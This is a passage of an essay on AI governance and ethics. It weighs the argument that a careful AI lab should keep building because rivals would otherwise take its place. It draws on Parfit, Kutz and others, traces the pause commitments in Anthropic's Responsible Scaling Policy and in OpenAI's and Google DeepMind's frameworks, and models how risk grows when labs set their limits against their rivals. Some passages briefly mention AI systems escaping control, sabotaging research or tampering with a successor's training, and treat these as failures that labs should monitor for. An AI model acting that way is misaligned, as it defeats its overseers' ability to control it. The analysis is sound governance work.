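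Derek Parfit gave the best-known answer in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. He argued that an act that makes no difference on its own can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. The people who together cause the harm are the smallest group who could have prevented it by all acting differently. That group includes both gunmen but not a bystander.

Four years later, Parfit changed his mind. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft in which he credits a paper by the philosopher Frank Jackson, he writes that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to what people together do. He thinks we should instead distinguish what would be right if we knew all the facts from what is right given what we have reason to believe. If ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts and we don't know which, we should close the floodgate that is certain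 to save nine, not one that would save either all ten or none. In practice, he thinks we should choose the act with the greatest expected goodness, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible result by its chance and adding these up.

By that standard, each gunman acts wrongly, because he can't be certain that the other will fire and hit. If there is even a 1% chance that the other man misses, holding fire gives the victim a 1% better chance of living. A lab that says its pause would change nothing would have to be certain about what its rivals will do, and it can't be.

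But a lab may instead say that pausing alone would make things worse. Parfit compares the case of the gunmen with one from the philosopher Donald Regan in which this is true:

| What two labs do | If harm is overdetermined | If stopping alone makes things worse |
|---|---|---|
| Both build | Bad | Second-best |
| Only one stops | Bad | Bad |
| Both stop | Best | Best |

Parfit pictures better outcomes as higher ground. The gunmen stand in a flat valley, where neither can climb by moving alone. In Regan's case, people who both choose the second-best outcome stand on a lower peak, and either would go downhill by moving alone. The modest version of the replaceability argument, that a lone pause achieves nothing, puts the labs in the valley. The stronger version puts the careful lab on the lower peak. (A careless lab is in a different position, because the world would be safer if it stopped alone.)

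Parfit thinks that when neither of two people can improve the outcome alone, each does the right thing given what the other does, but together they act wrongly if they could have done better. So even a sound replaceability argument could excuse the careful lab without justifying the race between labs.

Parfit also thinks that two people who want the best outcome, and know this about each other, would normally reach it. That outcome stands out, so each expects the other to aim for it. They could still fail if a "credible joker" persuaded each that the other would choose the worse act. Labs are harder to coordinate than Parfit's pair because they disagree about the danger and want to beat each other. But a chief executive who keeps predicting that rivals will never stop gives those rivals a reason to keep going.

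Other philosophers have tried to explain collective harm without a special rule about groups. Kagan (2011) discusses acts that are harmful if enough people do them, although no single act seems to matter. He argues that a single act can still have bad expected results. One person who buys a chicken probably changes nothing, but the purchase has a small chance of making the shop order another batch. Julia Nefsky replies that some harms have no such trigger point.

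For harms that build up gradually, Glover would hold each person responsible for a share of the harm. A hundred bandits who each steal one bean from each of a hundred villagers' bowls have taken everyone's lunch, even if no villager would notice the loss of a single bean. Each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total. By this reasoning, labs that each speed up a race slightly can't treat their own contribution as zero.

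### Whether a careful lab is complicit

In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz rejects the idea that people are accountable only for the difference they make. He argues that anyone who intentionally takes part in a collective harm is accountable for it. One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved so many aircraft that hardly any crew made a noticeable difference to the firestorm. Kutz still holds each crew accountable because it meant to take part in the raid.

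Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin put more weight on causal contribution. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), an accomplice is someone who knowingly and voluntarily does something that contributes, or might contribute, to a wrong that someone else commits. How serious this is depends on how bad the main wrong is, how much the accomplice knew, how large and how essential the contribution was, and whether the accomplice shared the wrongdoer's purpose. They also think complicity is sometimes the right choice. They discuss, for example, the aid agencies that had to decide in 1994 whether to stay in the Rwandan refugee camps, where the people who had carried out the genocide were in control and took some of the aid.

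If the careful lab's own model caused a catastrophe, the lab would be directly responsible, not an accomplice. Complicity matters when a rival causes the catastrophe and the careful lab has contributed to it.

The careful lab contributes to what its rivals do, because they learn from its models and hurry to match them. The lab also knows what it is contributing to, because it publishes warnings about the danger. Rivals would probably build powerful AI without its contribution, but the contribution may be essential to how soon they do.

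Lepora and Goodin would judge the lab less harshly for wanting the technology to be safe than they would a lab that didn't care. Kutz's test is also hard to apply between rivals, because companies trying to beat each other aren't carrying out a common plan. By Lepora and Goodin's standards, a careful lab would be a well-informed accomplice with a fairly good purpose, and it could defend its involvement if staying did enough good. The comparison with the aid agencies is too generous to the lab, though, because the agencies were feeding refugees, which is good in itself, and armed men took advantage of it. The lab's main contribution to the danger is building frontier AI, the activity it warns about.

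Kutz's test applies much more easily to the people inside a lab. An engineer who helps train a frontier model intends to do part of a joint project. If the model caused a disaster, Kutz would hold the engineer partly accountable, even if the company could have hired someone equally good within a week. The engineer could still argue that the project lowered the total risk, but could not escape accountability by arguing that another applicant would have done the same work.

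People can also easily underestimate their own responsibility. A response to MacAskill from the Oxford Uehiro Centre, a research centre for practical ethics, observes that people can feel wholly responsible for the good they do but less personally responsible for harm they share with others. Staff who take full credit for their lab's safety research but divide the blame for the race among the whole industry make the lab look better than it is.

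### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who says "others would do it anyway" may mean any of these:

- "My act changes nothing."
- "My act makes things better."
- "I am not to blame."

If a lab's work changes nothing because someone else would do it anyway, the lab has no safety reason to do it. Strict consequentialists would say that the lab may continue or stop as it likes. But anyone who thinks that building a possible catastrophe is at least somewhat wrong in itself would want a benefit to weigh against that wrong, and this defence offers none. The defence also conflicts with the lab's argument that the world needs a careful leader, which assumes that the lab's work has an effect.

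Blame is a separate matter because it depends largely on what people had reason to believe. In Parfit's example, someone does something that they have every reason to think will save another person's life, but it kills that person. They acted wrongly but don't deserve blame. Likewise, a lab that raised the risk after honest and careful research could be blameless. A lab that lowered the risk could still deserve blame if it cared only about money and never checked its effect on the risk. So even if a lab's leaders mean well, it may be wrong for them to continue.

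Labs therefore need to show that they make things better by continuing. That requires much more evidence, above all about how careful the lab that takes their place would be and how others would respond.

Even a real reduction in risk may not be enough to justify continuing. In the five-number example, continuing lowers the total risk from 20% to 15%. The careful lab's own AI accounts for 5 percentage points of that 15% (a 50% chance of being first times a 10% risk), and its rivals' AI accounts for the other 10. If the lab pauses and nobody follows, the rivals' AI accounts for all 20 points. Continuing therefore removes 10 points of risk that rivals would have caused and adds 5 points from the lab's own AI.

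A consequentialist subtracts the harm the lab causes from the harm it prevents. Many people, though, think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. If harm the lab causes counts *w* times as heavily as harm it fails to prevent, the lab may continue only if *w* is below *o*/*c*, where *o* is the risk if a rival is first and *c* is the risk if the careful lab is first. In this example, the limit is 2. The careful lab's chance of being first cancels out, so it does not affect the limit.

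The limit falls quickly as the rivals become more careful. If the likely successor would raise the risk only from 10% to 12%, *w* has to be below 1.2. In the pessimistic example, with risks of 45% and 50%, it has to be below about 1.1. MacAskill himself doubts that it is right to cause the deaths of 100 civilians as a side effect of saving 101 others. So a lab that is only slightly more careful than its successor could lower the total risk and still lack a defence that anyone who takes this distinction seriously would consider good.

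A defender could reply that the lab isn't creating a new danger. MacAskill considers a financial trader who does less harm than her replacement would have done. He compares her to a bystander who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one, which most people think is permissible. The comparison works if only the first lab to build a dangerous system matters, because the careful lab's smaller danger then replaces a rival's larger one. If every frontier lab could lose control of its own system, as in Gan's model of three labs, the careful lab adds to the danger from its rivals instead of replacing it.

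### The argument of autumn 2026

Scott Alexander's essay *Against SURA* brought these disagreements into the open. Alexander complains that people who want labs to stop unilaterally have no plan for what happens if the race continues. Mowshowitz instead starts from the view that if you are helping to build something that might kill everyone, the obvious thing to do is stop, and you need "a damn good reason" not to.

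Alexander and Mowshowitz partly disagree about who has to prove what. Nobody knows how careful the successor would be or whether governments would react, so whoever bears the burden of proof will probably lose. Mowshowitz's choice to put it on the lab seems more natural, because we normally expect a company to show that its product is safe enough before selling it, rather than expecting the neighbours to prove that it is dangerous. But once a careful lab is in the race, stopping could also make things worse, so people who demand that it stop still need to answer Alexander by explaining what would happen next.

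Vitalik thinks that racing to build AI before the bad guys do is a symmetric plan. He takes the term from an older essay by Alexander, who called logical debate an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right, and violence a symmetric one because it works equally well for anyone. Any side could adopt the plan, since each can be equally sure that it is the good one, and Vitalik thinks a typical conflict may be between two sides that both have good reasons to think so. He compares Alexander's careful proposal with a belligerent post by an American technology entrepreneur and concludes that the two plans are effectively the same, despite the difference in tone.

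This resembles the question "what if everyone did that?", and Alexander could answer, as Glover and Lyons do, that a rule which would be good if everyone followed it can be a bad guide for someone whose rivals won't. But the question is less hypothetical for AI labs than for Glover's scientist, because other labs already reason this way. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all began partly because their founders thought someone else would handle AI worse. If each new "careful" lab speeds up the race, some of the harm from everyone reasoning this way has already happened.

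Glover admits that many people would misuse subtle calculations about when an apparently wrong act makes no difference, but replies that a moral view can be correct even if it would be better to keep it quiet. A lab that prints the argument in its public safety policy can no longer keep it quiet. Rivals can then quote it, including those that wrongly believe they are more careful.

Alexander replied with analogies, which Pace reproduces. He supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils, although he thinks American party politics is evil and both parties lie. Someone who hates war can still think Ukraine shouldn't surrender unilaterally and that it's acceptable for arms manufacturers to supply it. Someone who wants every country to give up nuclear weapons can still oppose one country giving them up while its enemies keep theirs. Alexander hates Twitter but stays on it because bad people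 would dominate it if all the good ones left.

Pace offers different comparisons. In one, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, so a group of citizens arms itself to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In another, two countries race to build enough nuclear weapons to cause human extinction, and one of them does so only to get ahead of the other. In a third, a social network is so addictive that its users are dying, and a competitor is just as deadly but promises to improve once everyone has joined. In the last, a company working on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding and slightly smarter about safety than its rival's.

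In Pace's cases, the better side creates the same kind of danger as the worse one, and by their own account the AI labs do too. Alexander's cases fit this feature of AI much less well. Supplying Ukraine with shells or voting for a bad party doesn't risk killing everyone on Earth. Alexander's best example is nuclear weapons, which could cause a worldwide catastrophe. But a country can deter its enemies with a bomb that it never uses, whereas a lab that wants to win with superintelligence has to build it and probably turn it on.

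Alexander's cases deal better with what happens after one side withdraws. If Ukraine surrendered, Russia would win, and the replaceability argument rests on a similar prediction. Pace's first two cases include a government strong enough to stop both sides. If such a government existed for AI, it could impose the global pause that Alexander wants anyway. In the last case, Pace doesn't say what the rival would do if the better company stopped. So someone who already thinks the careful lab's presence lowers the risk has little reason to change their mind, though they may be less comfortable calling it the good side.

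The conditional pause that Irving proposes is also closer to a temporary ceasefire than to surrender. A country at war can offer a ceasefire without demanding that its soldiers desert, and it might be wrong to refuse to try if it had little to lose by trying.

### The people who were never asked

rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, a forum post about a publicity campaign by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quotes the institute's chief executive as objecting that "the public never agreed to the risks" of superintelligence. This complaint doesn't depend on whether a particular lab lowers or raises the total risk. People usually think they have a right to refuse even a fairly small danger that someone else wants to impose on them, especially if that person will make money from it.

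In MacAskill's story about Sophie, the people at risk never agreed to her taking the job, but he argues that they would agree if they understood the situation. A lab could likewise reply that anyone who had to choose between a 15% and a 20% chance of catastrophe would choose 15%.

They might, but most would first ask why those were the only choices. In the same example, the risk falls to 5% if everyone slows down. That option is missing partly because each lab won't stop unless the others do, so a lab can't fairly treat its rivals' refusal as fixed while refusing too. The imagined agreement also depends on the lab's own estimates. Someone who thought OpenAI was as careful as Anthropic would see no reason to accept any risk from Anthropic to keep it in front.

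It is also not enough that people would agree if someone asked them. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient who would probably want the operation, but has to ask a patient who is awake. Labs can ask the public, and have had years to do so.

Asking everyone is impossible, and requiring unanimous consent would rule out power stations and air travel. A pause also affects people who have had no say, including patients who might have lived if AI had found a treatment sooner. In most moral traditions, it is worse to expose people to a new danger than to withhold a benefit from them, but the patients' interests still matter.

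People usually consent to shared dangers through governments, which can grant or refuse licences for nuclear reactors and new drugs. A careful lab could answer much of the objection by supporting a law that let public authorities stop its training, and by complying if they did. The same decision would bind its rivals, so the lab would no longer have to fear that they would take its place.

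## How the argument weakens pause commitments before they are tested

Until public authorities can stop a lab's training, only the lab's own promise obliges it to stop. In September 2023, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) promised a pause whenever its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The RSP has also always had a competitor clause, which lets the lab relax its safeguards in response to what rivals do, or makes stricter safeguards conditional on it. Over two and a half years, this clause went from a rare exception to the main rule.

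### From emergency exception to general rule

The 2023 exception covered only a "situation of extreme emergency". Anthropic's example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, building AI so recklessly that it would probably soon cause a global catastrophe. A competitor with somewhat weaker safeguards would not have qualified. In such an emergency, Anthropic would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would explain its reasons as publicly as it could.

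Version 2, from October 2024, explained how a pause would work. Anthropic had to treat a new model as having crossed a danger threshold unless it could show that the model was well below it. If the required safeguards weren't ready, it could use stopgaps that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it would replace the model with a weaker one, or delete the weights if it couldn't protect them. It would also pause training any equally capable model until its security was good enough.

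A footnote in version 2 widened the exception so that the rival no longer had to be anything like a rogue state. Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if any other frontier developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and so seriously endangered the world. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the risk. If it lowered its safeguards, it would also acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

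Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards. But under the updated security standard for the next generation of models, Anthropic no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. It explained that the threats in question didn't call for such protection, and it applied the standard for the first time later that month. This change had nothing to do with rivals, but it shows that a lab can also avoid a pause by redefining the standard it has to meet.

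Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to stop unless a rival's recklessness excused it, but its rewritten policy lets it continue unless special circumstances oblige it to stop. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

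When Anthropic made this change, it wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The footnote in version 2 already let it lower its safeguards if a rival became reckless. Version 3 added permission to plan on continuing before any rival had become reckless.

Anthropic has since updated the policy four times. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) added that the company would "strongly consider" pausing even where nothing in the policy required it, which Anthropic said had been true all along. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) keeps the passage about a less safe world unchanged, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December.

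### When Anthropic must still wait

Appendix A of the policy contains the remaining obligations to delay. They concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by how far AI has automated AI research. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly helped double the pace of AI progress and even greater acceleration seems likely.

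| Situation when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model | What Appendix A requires |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is no longer significant |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' safety, and delay until this is done |
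| A competitor is close and its safety is weak or unclear | No delay |

Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any clearly better precaution that a competitor adopts at a similar cost, but it does not promise to delay in order to do so.

These rules follow the replaceability argument closely. Anthropic must wait if nobody could take its place, or if everybody who could is careful. If a less careful rival could take its place, which is the case the argument describes, Anthropic may continue. The standard of evidence also favours continuing, because Anthropic has to wait only when it has clear or strong evidence. If it can't tell how safe a rival's model is, neither obligation applies.

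The definition of a highly capable model began to matter in practice in November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a share filing of 10 November in which Anthropic says it has met the automated research threshold, judging by "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably didn't meet the threshold. So Anthropic appears to expect a highly capable model fairly soon. But it has also said that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so it would be hard to have clear evidence that no rival will soon have one too. And if the best grade any lab received for existential safety was a D+, few rivals could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Appendix A therefore probably won't require a delay when the model arrives.

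### How OpenAI and Google DeepMind handle the same problem

OpenAI added a competitor clause to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. If another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened, acknowledge the change publicly and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The clause is narrower than Anthropic's present policy because it applies only after a rival has acted and requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

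OpenAI's slowdown on Astra in August 2026 suggests that the framework can make the company slow down briefly while rivals keep training. It doesn't show that the company would keep its promise through a longer or more damaging pause.

Google DeepMind's clause is looser than OpenAI's, with no comparable list of conditions. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework presents the safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and says that Google's adoption of them may depend on whether other organizations adopt similar ones.

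OpenAI once took the opposite approach. In its 2018 charter, it worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, would become a race without time for precautions. It promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

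The charter and the replaceability argument both start from the danger of a race. According to the argument, a careful lab should stay in the race so that a careless one doesn't win. Under the charter, a careful lab leaves once another careful lab is about to win, which removes one source of pressure and adds its staff to the other lab's safety work. This doesn't help if the leader is careless, but it would help if both labs take safety seriously. In that case, the replaceability argument gives each lab a reason to continue only if it thinks the other is worse.

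An obvious weakness of the promise was that OpenAI would decide whether a rival was careful enough. Every lab tends to think it is the careful one, so OpenAI might never decide that a rival qualified, and it is still competing with Anthropic.

### Why a lab that accepts the argument can't promise a lone pause

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best plan to announce but no longer the best to follow when the time comes. In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the example of a flood plain. A government that wants to keep people from building there announces that it will never pay for dams. People build anyway, because they know that once houses stand there, the government will want to protect them.

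A promise to pause is useful because it holds when pausing puts a lab at a disadvantage. A lab needs no promise to stop when stopping has no downside. But the disadvantage is greatest when rivals are close behind and still training, which is also when the replaceability argument counts against pausing.

In the first example of the five-number model, the risk is 15% if the careful lab continues, 20% if it pauses alone and 5% if everyone slows down. Suppose a promise to pause, if everyone believed it, would give rivals and governments a 40% chance of arranging a general slowdown in time. If the lab always kept its word, the risk would be 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% = 14%. This is slightly lower than the 15% without a promise, so the promise is worth making.

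But there is a 60% chance that nobody has arranged anything when the time comes to pause. Keeping the promise then carries a 20% risk and breaking it a 15% risk, so a lab that cares only about lowering risk will break it. Others can work this out in advance, so they won't believe the promise or prepare, and the risk stays at 15%. The risk would be lowest, at 11%, if others believed the promise and the lab then broke it, which gives them another reason to doubt it.

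A lab can avoid this problem if it values keeping promises for their own sake, or if breaking one would hurt it more than pausing. It can also give someone else the power to decide. Anthropic's current arrangements do this only weakly. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic doesn't have to publish a new version until the day it takes effect, so it could lawfully drop a promise on the day it was due.

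A promise to pause if all rivals pause is easier to believe. The lab will still want to pause once the others have, because the risk is then 5%. As Irving points out, the difficulty is knowing whether they have paused.

### How small steps add up

Once a lab judges its safeguards by what rivals do, it may compare its risk with theirs instead of with a fixed limit. Suppose three labs each carry a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe, for a total of about 3%. They then take turns adding risk, and each allows itself to add up to a tenth of the existing total.

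| Round | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 1 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 2.2% | 2.4% | 2.5% | 7.1% |
| 4 | 2.9% | 3.1% | 3.3% | 9.4% |

The first lab adds only 0.3 percentage points of risk and can truthfully call this small, as can each of the others at every turn. But after four rounds the total risk has more than tripled and is still growing. If each lab had kept to a fixed limit of 1% regardless of what the others did, the total would have stayed at 3%. Anthropic's policy before 2026 aimed at that kind of limit.

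OpenAI's rule that it must stay safer than the rival it points to would stop these three labs at the start, because the first step would make Lab A the most dangerous. The rule is less effective if one lab doesn't follow it. If Lab C let its risk rise to 5%, the other two could each climb towards 5% and still be safer than Lab C. The total risk would then be nearly 15%, compared with 7% if only Lab C had raised its risk.

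Whether marginal reasoning is mistaken depends on the danger. Terrorists who want help with a known weapon need only one model that will give it. If a rival's model already does, a second model with equally weak safeguards adds little. Losing control of an AI system is different, because each lab's system could escape on its own and a rival's recklessness doesn't make one's own system safer. The table fits loss of control much better than it fits terrorism.

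Anthropic's policy has rules that should make such drift easier to see. If Anthropic thinks the industry's absolute risk is high and relies partly on marginal reasoning to go ahead, it has to explain how that reasoning affected its decision, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. It also promises to disclose when its own models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total risk, but the policy sets no limit on that total.

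Chris Painter of METR raised a similar worry when TIME reported the rewrite. Painter welcomed the emphasis on publishing risks but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. A promise to stop at a fixed threshold has faults, but it does create such a moment.

### How the forecast can make itself true

The no-response premise is a forecast about people whose decisions depend partly on what the labs say. Suppose a government would train inspectors for AI data centres only if it saw at least a 25% chance that the labs would agree to a pause within a few years. If every lab insists that it won't stop alone, officials may put the chance at 10% and do nothing. Without inspectors, no lab can be sure that another has stopped, so nobody pauses and the officials' doubts prove correct. If they had started at 30%, they would have trained the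 inspectors, and the pause might have happened even if the labs' views about the danger were the same.

The competitor clauses add to the problem because they tie each company's commitments to its rivals' behavior. Google's adoption of its safeguards may depend on what others adopt, Anthropic won't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own, and OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another company does. Each position makes sense by itself, but if a manager at any of the three wants to prepare for a pause, the other two policies offer a good reason not to.

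Anthropic gave the hostile political climate as one of its reasons for version 3. That description was fair, and one company's policy surely wasn't the main cause of the climate. But if governments are still unprepared in two years, it will be harder to treat their inaction as independent evidence that they wouldn't respond to a pause, because the labs will have spent that time telling them not to expect a pause.

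The argument could also make regulation more likely. Officials have less reason to pass a law if they believe that labs will stop themselves, so Anthropic may have made the need for regulation clearer by admitting that it can't guarantee safety alone. Anthropic also writes that third parties with authority over all frontier developers would probably be the best way to put its recommendations into practice. The effect on regulation depends on whether officials conclude that a law is needed or that nothing can stop the race.

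### The case for dropping the promise

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and had earlier promoted if-then commitments, defended version 3 when it came out. He doubts that pausing alone would do much good while others carry on, so he doesn't want a policy that forces a company to do it. He also argues that the old promise distorted judgment. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold could halt the company, its staff are under great pressure to find that it hasn't, or that the safeguards are good enough.

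Anthropic's experience suggests that this pressure had ample opportunity to influence its decisions about thresholds. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. But it admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, so that less would depend on that determination.

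An even closer call came in the summer. Zinner reports that Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration of AI progress below the threshold, a factor of 2. METR saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking they hadn't. If crossing it had meant an open-ended pause, the company's future might have depended on a difference of 0.03 in a very uncertain estimate.

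In November, Anthropic declared the threshold met, based partly on forecasts. By then, crossing it no longer meant a pause, so the declaration is what one would expect from Karnofsky's argument. It doesn't strongly confirm the argument, though, because it appeared in a document for investors, and a company selling shares has legal reasons not to understate its risks. Zinner adds that outsiders can't check the forecasts because Anthropic hasn't released enough of them.

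Arguments over where the line was continued after Anthropic dropped the promise. The company has revised the threshold twice since February. Originally, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. From April, progress had to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI's help. From 8 July, it also had to be twice as fast as the best sustained pace the company had seen without that help, and further acceleration had to be likely, not just possible. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which had "proven difficult to operationalize". That may well be true, but the July revision made the threshold harder to cross a week before the date that METR examined.

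Williams and Freund, in their analysis of version 3 for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), also see a benefit in candour. They thought Anthropic was never likely to pause under the old policy. If so, an honest account of what it will do is more useful to governments than a promise it wouldn't keep, because regulators who know that Anthropic will probably continue can plan for that.

This is a good reason to drop an empty promise, but a promise can be useful even if it isn't fully believable. Anthropic counts the "forcing function" among the old policy's successes, because the prospect of a pause gave staff a deadline for finishing their safeguards. It hopes that public goals will have the same effect, although it calls them "not hard commitments". A team that misses such a goal has to explain itself, while under the old policy it might have delayed a model. Anthropic could also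 have kept the promise and let outsiders decide whether a model had crossed a threshold, since they would have had less to lose by admitting it.

### What would make a lab stop

Outside Appendix A, Anthropic can still pause by choice, as it did in November. According to the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models "than we had at that time". *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Its shares rose by about 7% after the announcement, so investors apparently didn't object to the six-week delay. This shows that a lab can stop for a while without a binding promise, but it also means that outsiders must trust the company's judgment about when to stop again and for how long.

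The other kind is the one Amodei promises if Anthropic ever comes to believe that nobody can build AI safely. If nobody can make AI safe, the careful lab's system is as dangerous as anyone else's, so *c* equals *o* in the five-number model. The lab then gives up nothing by stopping, even if rivals continue, as they presumably would. This pause is therefore consistent with the replaceability argument.

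This condition is extreme. A lab that put the risk at 45% under its own leadership and 50% under a rival's would be far from believing that safe AI was impossible, and by the replaceability argument it should continue. Failed safeguards are also poor evidence of impossibility, because engineers can always hope that the next version will work. This hope is especially easy for Amodei to keep, since he thinks the size of the risk depends on developers' choices. Mowshowitz considers this belief in careful execution the only way to justify Anthropic's strategy.

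A more useful stopping rule would depend on how much safer the careful lab's models are than its rivals'. If the lab's extra precautions stopped making a noticeable difference, it would lose its reason for staying in front, long before anyone had shown that safe AI was impossible. Evaluators inside several labs could check for this by comparing how often each lab's models try to escape or sabotage research, and by testing whether the careful lab's methods still find problems that its rivals miss.

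A lab could also name failures that would make it stop regardless of what its rivals did. It might stop if it could no longer follow what its AI systems were doing in its own research, if it caught a model tampering with the training of its successor, or if outside reviewers twice rejected its argument that catastrophic risk was contained. But a lab that accepts the replaceability argument would have reason to break this promise when the time came, as it would any other promise to pause, unless someone else could enforce it.

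Anthropic will soon have a chance to write a pause commitment. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), the company plans a new framework for the pace of AI development, to go with its rules on dangerous models. The framework is due by January 15, 2027, the same month the company must decide whether to resume training.
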